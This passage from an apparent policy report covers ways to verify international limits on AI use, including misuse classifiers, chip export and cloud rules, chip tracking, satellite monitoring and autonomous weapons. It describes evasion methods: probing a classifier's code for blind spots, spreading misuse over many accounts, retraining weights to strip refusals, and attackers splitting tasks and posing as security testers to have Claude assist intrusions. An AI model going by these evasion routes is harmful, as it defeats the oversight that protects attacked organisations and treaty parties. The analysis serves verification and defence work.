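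Each side has reason to distrust the classifier. The inspected state will want to examine its code, because the verifying state could design it to flag every mention of a particular naval base and so learn who was asking about it. But an inspected state that has studied the code can find requests that the classifier misses. The parties could allow a few neutral experts to examine the classifier, or publish its general design and keep the test content secret. They could also forbid languages in which the classifier performs badly. Harack and colleagues mention a rule that allows only one language for this reason.

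The false flags described earlier become a serious burden on a large service. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, and one in a million breaks the agreement. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags one permitted request in a thousand will produce 900 correct flags a day and about a million false ones. At one minute per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days, and almost everything they read would be permitted requests from another country's citizens.

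A slower, more careful classifier could check the flags before inspectors do. If it also recognised 90 percent of the violations and dismissed 99 percent of the false flags, about 10,800 flags would remain, 810 of them violations. Inspectors might be able to handle that many.

But this calculation assumes that the second classifier can detect a difference that the first one missed. Suppose the violations are all searches for software flaws by attackers, and honest security researchers send another 100,000 similar requests every day. The transcripts look the same, so both classifiers will treat them the same way, and only about 1 percent of the remaining flags will be violations. The verifying state would need information from outside the transcript, such as the user's identity or the software maker's records, rather than more classifiers.

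Counting flags by account can help inspectors detect large campaigns. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 permitted requests a month would receive about one false flag, while an account that sends 1,000 requests, half of them forbidden, would receive about 450. A security researcher might receive just as many, but there are far fewer accounts than requests, so inspectors could ask the operator to explain each heavily flagged account. A violator's best countermeasure is to spread the campaign over many accounts, and a state that operates the service can create as many as it likes. Counting by account is therefore more useful against criminals and foreign agencies than against the operator's own government.

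### American conditions on exported chips

Governments already set conditions on what foreigners may do with sensitive technology. An end-use condition forbids certain purposes, such as making missiles, and an end-user condition forbids certain recipients, such as an army. These conditions are unilateral, but they are the closest existing arrangement to a check on how foreigners use AI hardware.

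In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and began to consider them case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters must also certify that military and blacklisted users will not receive remote access to the chips.

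The exporter must also describe how the buyer checks its own customers' identities, how it secures the building, and which customers in China, Russia and six other places will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's permission to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. This condition is unusual because it covers what the chips are used to produce as well as the chips themselves.

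An independent American laboratory must test each shipment of chips, or a sample of it, before it leaves the United States. By measuring speed and memory, the laboratory can confirm that the exporter is selling the permitted chip, but not what the chip will be used for in China. The exporter depends largely on the buyer for that information. The bureau promises to confirm the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate", but specifies no access to the buyer's logs and no check on its computations. A front company renting chips for an army could appear on the list of remote users under its own harmless name.

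Corporate ownership makes it harder to check who uses a system. In September 2025 the bureau extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Six weeks later it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). During the suspension, a blacklisted company could more easily obtain technology through an unlisted subsidiary.

### American conditions on cloud access

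Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

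The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant amount of computing to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

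According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that starts out with permitted customers but later exceeds the limit on computing for Chinese customers needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already over the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Sites that share their work through a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

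The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. This equals roughly 760 H200 chips, so a customer could rent dozens of eight-chip servers without reaching the limit. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train leading models abroad or serve them to many users, but it would not prevent a small military team from renting one server to analyse satellite images.

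The rule depends mostly on who the customer is, which is easier to establish than what the customer is doing. It makes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. These need no licence because the bureau does not consider them a comparable threat. A data centre that relies on this exception has to know what its customer is running. It could face the same difficulty as a treaty inspector, since a customer might use most of its rented chips for recommendations and a few for something else.

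Baker and colleagues point out that limits on whole countries also block harmless uses. If exporters could verify how buyers used their chips, governments might allow more sales and still keep the chips away from military users. Exporters are still far from that kind of verification. The American rules of 2026 require promises about use and investigations of ownership, but none of the cryptographic or hardware evidence described earlier.

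### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is the best-known test of these controls. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its blacklist, which bars them from buying advanced chips without a licence. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the reason as suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

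The department has not publicly established a violation. In its filing, it refers to a "significant risk" that the companies are or may become involved in diversion (quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it obeys all applicable laws. Members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

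The two suspicions about Megaspeed are legally different. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal. Until the week before the blacklisting, renting out chips that stayed in Southeast Asia was outside the export rules, according to the interpretation in Wiley Rein's alert. The bureau now takes a stricter view of some earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster call its assertions about them contestable. So even a complete record of who had used Megaspeed's chips might not have shown whether the company had broken a rule. An agreement between states would have the same problem if it limited exports but did not cover remote access.

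### What AI companies have detected

Companies that run AI services see much more than chip exporters do, because the requests pass through their computers. They can combine the text of a request with account details, payment records and patterns of use over several weeks. Some publish reports on the misuse they find, including misuse they attribute to governments.

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The attackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The attackers divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless, and told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. This is an example of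 the context problem, because the false story made the attackers' requests look like legitimate security work.

Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, investigated it for about ten days and closed the accounts. Its report is good evidence that an operator can detect a large campaign even when the individual requests look innocent. It is weaker evidence of who was responsible. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the group, but published few technical details that would let another government check this. Such reports also cannot show what share of state-linked misuse the companies find, because nobody knows how much they miss.

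In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a surveillance tool and write sales material for it. According to that material, the tool searched Western social media for posts about protests against China and passed reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI thought the tool itself relied on another company's model, apparently a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, and learned about the surveillance only because the users had also asked ChatGPT for help.

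A verifying state would also need to consider who made the report. In both cases, an American company accused users in a rival country. The company had a commercial reason to protect its service and no obvious reason to hide what it had found. A company asked to report on its own government's use of its models would be in a very different position, and its government might forbid it to say anything. A treaty could require such reports from both sides, but the verifying state would still need independent access to the transcripts to check whether the reports left anything out.

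### Open-weight models on private machines

When a state runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nearly all of this evidence disappears. No outside company receives the requests, checks the user's identity or keeps a log. The state can remove any classifier that came with the model. If it keeps transcripts, nobody else can tell whether they are complete. The same is true of a secret model that a state has trained for itself.

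Company reports are therefore most informative about users who depend on someone else's service. A government might still choose a foreign service because it is better than any model the government can run at home, as the attackers in Anthropic's case may have done. Once the government can download a model good enough for the task, it can use that model instead and avoid the risk of detection.

Developers can build some safeguards into a model's weights, so that every copy includes them. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to refuse to help violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of work. But a user who has the weights can usually remove a refusal with further training, and small changes need relatively little computing. Harack and colleagues note that researchers have had some success in making models hard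 to retrain, but much more work is needed to find out whether such protection can withstand a skilled attacker. Even with this protection, a model with no connection to the outside world could not check the context of a request, such as whether a user who claims to be a defender is one.

Scher and Thiergart explain that monitoring a model's use is difficult because it has to include every copy. For models that are still secret, they see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. For models that are already public, states would have to control the hardware instead. The parties could require declared data centres to refuse any model whose hash is not on an approved list. Harack and colleagues doubt that such a strict rule would be practical, because so many people already use open-weight models. Even if it were, it would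 apply only to the chips the parties had declared.

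## Checking that nothing is running undeclared

A state could pass every inspection of its declared data centres while running a forbidden model in a building it has not reported. The verifying state therefore also has to establish that the other state has no undeclared system large enough to fall under the agreement.

### Why a negative claim is harder to prove

To confirm that no undeclared system exists, inspectors would have to rule out every place where one could be, because finding nothing in one building rules out only that building. Confirming that a certain model produced a certain answer is easier, since they need to re-run only that answer.

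*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China, run by over 60 companies. If one of 1,000 data centres contained a forbidden cluster and inspectors visited 100 at random, they would have a 10 percent chance of visiting the right one. Even visiting all 1,000 might not help, because a state could hide the chips in a factory or on a military base instead.

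Negotiators can make the search manageable by setting a size threshold, so that inspectors can ignore laptops and small office servers. They can also make it a violation simply to leave chips undeclared. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required each side to keep its remaining missiles at declared sites or in transit between them, so a missile anywhere else was a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with it. Under a similar rule for AI, inspectors who found 500 undeclared chips in a warehouse would not have to find out what the chips were computing to establish a violation.

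The parties can also track advanced chips instead of searching a whole country for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend this approach because few factories make these chips and a hidden site may be hard to detect. If inspectors have a complete list of the chips and confirm where each one is, they can rule out a secret data centre containing any of them.

### What satellites and electricity use reveal

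Data centres need power and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for them with satellite and infrared images, and with electricity data from spies or grid meters.

Epoch AI, a research group, used commercial satellite images to study the cooling equipment at a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so outsiders can use the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power a building's computers can draw. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Similar buildings elsewhere on the campus had so few cooling units that they probably do not house powerful AI chips.

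The images also helped show which buildings were in use. Moving fan blades left coloured traces, and water vapour hung over a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also cites parked cars, and concludes that three buildings, with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, were operating by August 2026. Workers had begun clearing the land in October 2023, about 20 months before the first building was in use, so a foreign government would have had plenty of warning.

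No image showed a chip, so Cottier and Bye inferred the number and type of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Huawei's documents describe the servers as suitable for both training and inference, and the images do not show which the chips were doing.

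A hidden site would be harder to assess, because Epoch AI knew where to look and used company disclosures and a local government announcement, which a state with a secret project would not publish. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could build underground or disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity. They also caution that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations. Everlyn and colleagues put the capacity of China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, so an error of 1 percent would exceed Horinger's current consumption. Published estimates of that capacity differ by a factor of 15.

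Horinger's figure is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 15 megawatts, which an analyst might notice if the site were new and stood alone. A hundred chips would need 150 kilowatts, which is less than many ordinary office buildings use.

### Counting chips

The parties could keep an account of chips like the one nuclear inspectors keep of plutonium:

missing chips = chips made + imported − exported − scrapped − counted at declared sites

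Nuclear inspectors call the result "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, even when nobody is cheating, because every entry contains errors.

Factory records, sales, customs data and bank transfers can all supply entries. The supply of important parts provides another check. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's chip output currently depends on how much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, it can get. Inspectors who knew how much of this memory had reached Huawei could calculate the most chips it could have made, though smuggled memory would make that figure too low.

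Estimates made without access to such records vary enormously. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand for AI services that China has at least the equivalent of about 558,000 H100s. If the chips are in use only a fifth of the time, the total rises to 2.8 million. Inspectors with access to factories could count new chips much more accurately, but they would still have to trace chips sold before the agreement, some of which may have arrived illegally. The American congressman Bill Foster told Reuters of credible reports of large-scale smuggling.

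Even a perfect count of the chips inside a country would omit those its companies rent abroad. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, cites an estimate that Chinese users would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The estimate came out in October, before the new American rule on cloud access took effect. An agreement would have to assign such chips to the country of the user, the owner or the data centre, or to more than one of them.

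### Registries and location checks

An inventory of chips soon goes out of date unless inspectors can tell whether the chips have moved. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method that could begin immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This method requires physical access, which many governments would resist.

Chips can also report their location remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The main weakness is that someone who extracted the key from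 the chip could have another machine near the server answer instead.

Nvidia's version, part of a tool called Fleet Intelligence, measures delays in this way, according to The Decoder. The tool was optional when Nvidia announced it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly the number at Horinger alone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in audits.

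Congress may soon require such checks by law. The Chip Security Act passed a House committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June by the bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), would add a version of it to the annual defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, which could be regular inspections, statements from a trusted company, or messages to nearby servers like those described above. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the act to require only ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

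The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures that lawmakers want in the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last needed to attach three chip bills to the package. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December.

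This would be a registry for American export controls, of limited use for checking a mutual agreement. Huizenga's version excludes chips in the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about American systems. It also excludes chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, some of which can run smaller open-weight models. Because it applies to American exports, it would not cover the Huawei chips at Horinger.

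China also distrusts the technology. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could track their location and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Beijing objected again in July 2026, when American lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Huizenga's version would not let the department demand a remote off switch, but China would still have to trust the manufacturer not to include one. A mutual agreement would probably need software that both countries had examined and a registry that included the chips each keeps at home.

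### Comparing declared work with capacity

A registered chip in a declared building can still do undeclared work. Inspectors can look for this with compute accounting, which compares the work an operator has reported with the amount its chips could have done.

A data centre with 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator's logs account for 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 would be enough to keep more than 970 chips busy all month. The operator may say that these chips were idle. Power meters can help check this, because idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones.

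A more careful violator would exaggerate how long its declared work took. Inspectors would then need to know how quickly the chips could have done that work and how much power it should have used. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to distinguish kinds of work by power use alone if a state were trying to deceive the sensors, though temporary access to the operator's code might help.

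The precision of power readings is another limit. Even if they met Lucid's 10 percent target, the error at a site the size of Horinger could amount to more than 11,000 chips. Network taps could reduce the uncertainty.

Some methods for checking limits on training would not help at all against forbidden uses. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose restricting the flow of data into and out of groups of perhaps 128 chips. This would prevent each group from contributing efficiently to a large training run, but it deliberately leaves the group able to run inference, such as answering users' questions.

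### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

People who know about an undeclared AI system can reveal it, whatever its size. Western intelligence agencies spent several years watching Iran build a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain before the American, British and French leaders exposed it in 2009. A secret AI project might be easier to hide than an enrichment plant, but people still have to buy the chips, install them and use the results.

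The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with ten people and over 99 percent with 500. The true figure for 500 people would probably be lower, since most of them might not realise that the work was forbidden, and a government could choose staff for their loyalty. Even so, a large secret data centre is much more likely to be reported than a single server, because more people would know about it.

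Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as American financial regulators do. Under the US programme, informants can receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank agreed to pay $415 million. The parties to an AI agreement would need another way to fund rewards, because a state that breaks the agreement may never pay a fine. They would also have to protect informants from their own governments, perhaps by offering asylum to them and their families.

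A government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, where each employee could speak without having to seek out a foreign official. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, but for small systems, the doubts of Baker and colleagues seem more justified.

The methods differ in the size of undeclared system they can find. The sizes below are rough estimates, because nobody has tested these methods on a state trying to hide AI chips.

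| Method | What it could plausibly find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | A new site with around 10,000 chips or more | A few servers in an ordinary building |
| Chip accounts | A shortage larger than the error in the count | A smaller number of chips, or chips rented abroad |
| Location checks | A single registered chip that has moved | Chips that nobody registered |
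| Power meters and logs | Undeclared work using more than about 10 percent of a declared site, if Lucid meets its target | Smaller jobs, and work at other sites |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | A system of any size, if someone who knows about it talks | A project with a few loyal staff |

### What a small error in the count could hide

Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If inspectors tried to locate them all and failed to find 1 percent, about 9,070 chips would be missing. Those chips would use about 14 megawatts, a third of the power Epoch AI estimates for the first building at Horinger.

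Huawei reported in 2025 that one of these chips, working in a large cluster, generated about 1,900 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Newer models are more capable, but one of similar size and design should run at a broadly similar speed. The missing chips could then generate:

9,070 × 1,900 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.5 trillion tokens per day

That is enough for 3 billion answers of 500 tokens each, or for about 860,000 AI agents working at the same time, each generating 20 tokens per second. A real service would produce less, since its chips would also have to process incoming requests and would sometimes be idle or broken.

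The same chips would be nearly useless for training a leading model. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times that of Horinger. The missing chips have the capacity of about 6,900 H100s. Even if they were just as efficient, they would need nearly 14 years to complete a training run that took Colossus 2 one month.

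| Error in the count | Missing chips | Answers of 500 tokens per day | Time to match one month of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9,070 | 3 billion | 14 years |
| 0.1 percent | 907 | 300 million | 140 years |
| 0.01 percent | 91 | 30 million | 1,400 years |

An error of 1 percent would be excellent by current standards. For the Horinger campus alone, Cottier and Bye's upper estimate exceeds their central one by the equivalent of 60,000 H100s, or about 79,000 Ascend 910C chips. That is nearly 9 percent of all the 910Cs sold.

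The results for training and inference differ so much because training a leading model is one enormous job that is of little use until nearly finished, while inference consists of many small jobs, each useful on its own. A violator that already has the weights also does not need to train a model. Inspectors could therefore be confident that nobody was secretly training a leading model, yet have little idea whether someone was using an existing one for a forbidden purpose.

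Some military uses need very few chips, even for training. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that a company trained a model to recognise military objects and later sold Iran a satellite, which Iran used to target American bases. Sixteen A800s fit in two servers, which together use about as much electricity as a few kettles.

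### Open-weight models and copied weights

Chip accounting works because making an advanced chip takes a rare and expensive factory. By contrast, anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, and the original shows no sign of it. A registry can list the copies a state has declared, but no inspection can prove there are no others.

Once an open-weight model is released, every government can keep a copy, and a later agreement cannot recall those copies. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among the latest striking Chinese open-weight releases. If a model's weights are secret, strong security can keep outsiders from stealing them, but it does not prevent the developer's own government from taking a copy.

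Some restrictions on use are arguably impossible to verify. If a state can break a rule with one server and a downloaded model, inspectors have almost nothing to look for. The server is too small to spot by satellite, and its chips would fall within the margin of error of any chip count. Better hardware checks would not solve the problem, because the state could use older chips that lack them. The verifying state would have to rely on informants or on seeing the results of the forbidden use.

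The usual reply is that a state with an open-weight model can skip training but still needs many chips to run it at large scale. At the speed Huawei reported, a million agents generating 20 tokens per second each would need over 10,000 chips. A cluster that large could show up in satellite images or good chip accounting, and many people would have to know about it.

But a use can affect many people without needing many chips. Suppose a government wanted a model to read 50 private messages a day from each of 100 million people. At 50 tokens per message, that is 250 billion tokens a day. Chips read text faster than they write it, and Huawei reported a reading speed of about 6,700 tokens per second per chip. About 430 chips would be enough, which is less than 0.05 percent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. A smaller model would need even fewer.

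The reply is therefore convincing for uses that require a lot of computing, such as running huge numbers of agents, but not for every use that affects many people. In the surveillance example, the verifying state would be more likely to learn about the project from people than from monitoring chips, because the government would need access to the messages, and staff at telephone and internet companies might notice. A military planner who uses an open-weight model on a single server doesn't need that kind of help from outsiders.

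## AI built into weapons and other mobile devices

Unlike a planner's server, which stays in one place, a drone that picks its own targets carries its computer with it, and most of the verification methods that work in a data centre don't work on a drone. Its chip uses too little power to show up in satellite images or electricity data, and the drone has no network cable to tap. Inspectors could in principle recompute its decisions by running the approved model on the video it recorded. But a one-way attack drone destroys its recording when it explodes, unless it has already transmitted the video over a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming.

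Secrecy is another obstacle, because a state that showed a rival how its drones recognise tanks would also reveal how to disguise them. Such concerns help explain the low rating Harack and colleagues gave to agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

There are also far more drones than inspectors could examine. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, few enough to count one by one. Ukraine's government says the country made more than two million drones in 2024. Soldiers use up many of them within weeks, so a registry would always be out of date.

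Civilian devices are easier to check than weapons, since a foreign government can buy a delivery drone or a driverless car and take it apart. But soldiers attach explosives to commercial drones, so a device that passed inspection as civilian may later be used as a weapon.

### Software updates after an inspection

A drone's autonomy depends mostly on software, unlike a missile's range, which depends on its engine and fuel and can't be increased without building a different missile. A remotely piloted drone with a camera and a modest processor already has the hardware it needs to choose and attack a target alone, and a technician can load the missing program in minutes. An inspection therefore reveals little about what the drone will do even a day later.

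Random sampling does not solve this problem. Suppose 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 drones carries forbidden software. By the sampling formula given earlier, inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But with a day's notice, the state could reload the approved software on those 1,000 drones and restore the forbidden software after the inspectors left.

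Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has produced a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), that calls on states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to delete "significant" because the word allows permissive interpretations. Either way, the state updating a weapon would decide whether the update needed a review and carry out the review itself.

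Under the same draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during use. A weapon that could do so might no longer match the version that inspectors had seen, even if no technician had altered it.

When the group met in September 2026, its chair explained that the working definition of these weapons depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. Inspectors therefore do not have to judge intent, but it is unclear whether a drone that lacks only a piece of software counts as capable. Counting such drones would bring a vast number of ordinary drones under the definition, while excluding them would let a state keep its fleet outside the definition until it loaded the software.

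### Three claims about human control

States disagree on what human control means. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it, such as limiting a weapon's targets, area and operating time, and ensuring that people can switch it off. In September the wording became "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, another United Nations transcript shows. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide the form of control for itself, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

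A workable definition is that a weapon is under human control when people can stop it and decide what it attacks, and know enough to decide well. Each condition needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could establish it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A human can intervene | A test in which an operator calls off an attack, including one with a jammed radio link | An update removes the function after the test |
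| A human approved a given strike | A signed, time-stamped approval that matches the weapon's own log | A program signs with the officer's key |
| The approval was informed | A recording of what the officer saw and for how long, interviews, and exercises with planted false targets | Officers take more care when they know that someone is testing them |

A commander can have the final decision to fire and still be misinformed about the target. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had approved the shot and could have held fire, but crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the ship's own computers recorded it climbing. American investigators could establish this because they had the recordings and could interview the crew, while Iran had access to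 neither.

An operator can intervene only if there is enough time. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second selects a target 150 metres away, which it will reach in five seconds. If the video takes one second to reach the operator, the operator needs three seconds to recognise a mistake, and the abort command takes half a second to reach the drone, half a second is left. A test would have to measure these times in realistic conditions, because the existence of an abort button proves very little.

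An approval can cover one target or hundreds. The chair of the UN group distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have selected themselves and a category of targets from which the weapon selects. For example, an officer who approves an attack on one column of tanks has chosen the targets, but approving attacks on any tank in a valley until midnight leaves that choice to the weapon. A record with only a signature and a time would not show which kind of approval the officer gave.

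It is hardest to establish whether an approval was informed. An officer who approves 400 targets in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, which may be enough for a warship at sea but far too little for a house in a city. Exercises could provide better evidence. If instructors hid 20 false targets among the real ones and the officer approved 18 of them, the officer's approvals would be a poor safeguard. A state could share such results without revealing how a weapon works, although it would probably not want a rival to know how often its officers make mistakes.

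### What the US-China commitments would require

The two presidents reached an understanding in Lima that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. In peacetime there are no launch decisions to inspect, and after a nuclear strike an inspection would come too late. The most a state could show in advance is that its launch equipment cannot work until a person acts, for example by turning a key. Neither country is likely to let the other examine that equipment. Even if one did, the evidence would not show that a leader with a few minutes to decide, relying on warnings filtered by AI, would make an informed decision.

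American accounts of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions differ, and verifying each version would require very different evidence. If a human must take part in every military decision that AI makes, the verifying state would need approval records for an enormous number of decisions, many of them secret. If a human must only authorise each major operation, the orders that armed forces already sign would be enough, but the commitment would restrict almost nothing. China's published principle of human control is looser still, since a working off switch might satisfy it. None of these commitments requires the human to be informed.

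### Keeping AI away from the trigger

Inspectors could check only that a weapon's AI cannot fire it, rather than examine the whole weapon. Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed this in a 2021 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The parties would designate the parts that AI must not control, such as a bomb's release mechanism, as "verification zones", and inspectors would examine only the software in those zones. If they found that no AI could control those parts, the weapon would comply, whatever its AI did elsewhere. The inspected state could therefore keep the weapon's navigation system and sensors secret.

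On a drone that drops bombs, inspectors might trace every connection to the release mechanism and confirm that only a command from the operator's radio can open it. But a one-way attack drone has no separate firing function, because it attacks by flying into the target. To keep AI from controlling the attack, inspectors would have to keep it from steering the drone, which would also rule out many legitimate autopilots.

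The verification zone also ends at the drone itself, so the drone would pass inspection even if a program at the base sent the radio command in place of an officer. To detect this, inspectors would have to extend the zone to the control station, where the inspected state has even more to hide.

### Limiting on-board computing power

States could also agree to limit the computing power of the processors in weapons. Inspectors could check a chip's type without seeing any software, and a state could not get around the limit with a software update. Mittelsteadt proposes similar hardware inspections, in which inspectors would look for AI chips in a weapon and find out which parts of it those chips control.

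Recognising a target takes very little computing. YOLOv8n, a small open-source program that finds objects in images, needs about 8.7 billion operations per image, or 261 billion per second at 30 images per second. The AI processor in a high-end iPhone from 2023 can perform 35 trillion operations per second, more than 100 times as many. A limit low enough to prevent target recognition would also prevent a drone from avoiding trees or finding its way home without satellite navigation.

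Some autonomous weapons need no modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, flies over an area and dives at radar transmitters without an operator choosing each one. A limit on computing could make weapons more dangerous to civilians, because a state that wanted autonomy anyway might use cruder programs that mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Such a limit would be more useful against systems that need large models, such as a swarm that makes its own battle plan on board.

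### Proving that an approved model is installed

A weapon's chip could use attestation to report which model it has loaded. Harack and colleagues also raise the possibility of encrypting a model so that only a key inside a particular device could unlock it. To keep other models off the device, the chip would have to reject any software without an approved signature.

The signature would have to cover all the weapon's software, because the model may do no more than recognise a lorry, and a few lines of ordinary code can determine whether the weapon then waits for permission or attacks.

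The main objection concerns who signs the updates. If the inspected state can sign them alone, it can approve whatever it likes. If the verifying state has to sign as well, a country at war would need its rival's permission to fix its weapons' software, and the rival could learn about a weakness from the fix or delay approval until after a battle. A neutral body might be more acceptable, but it would have to work as fast as the armies' own programmers.

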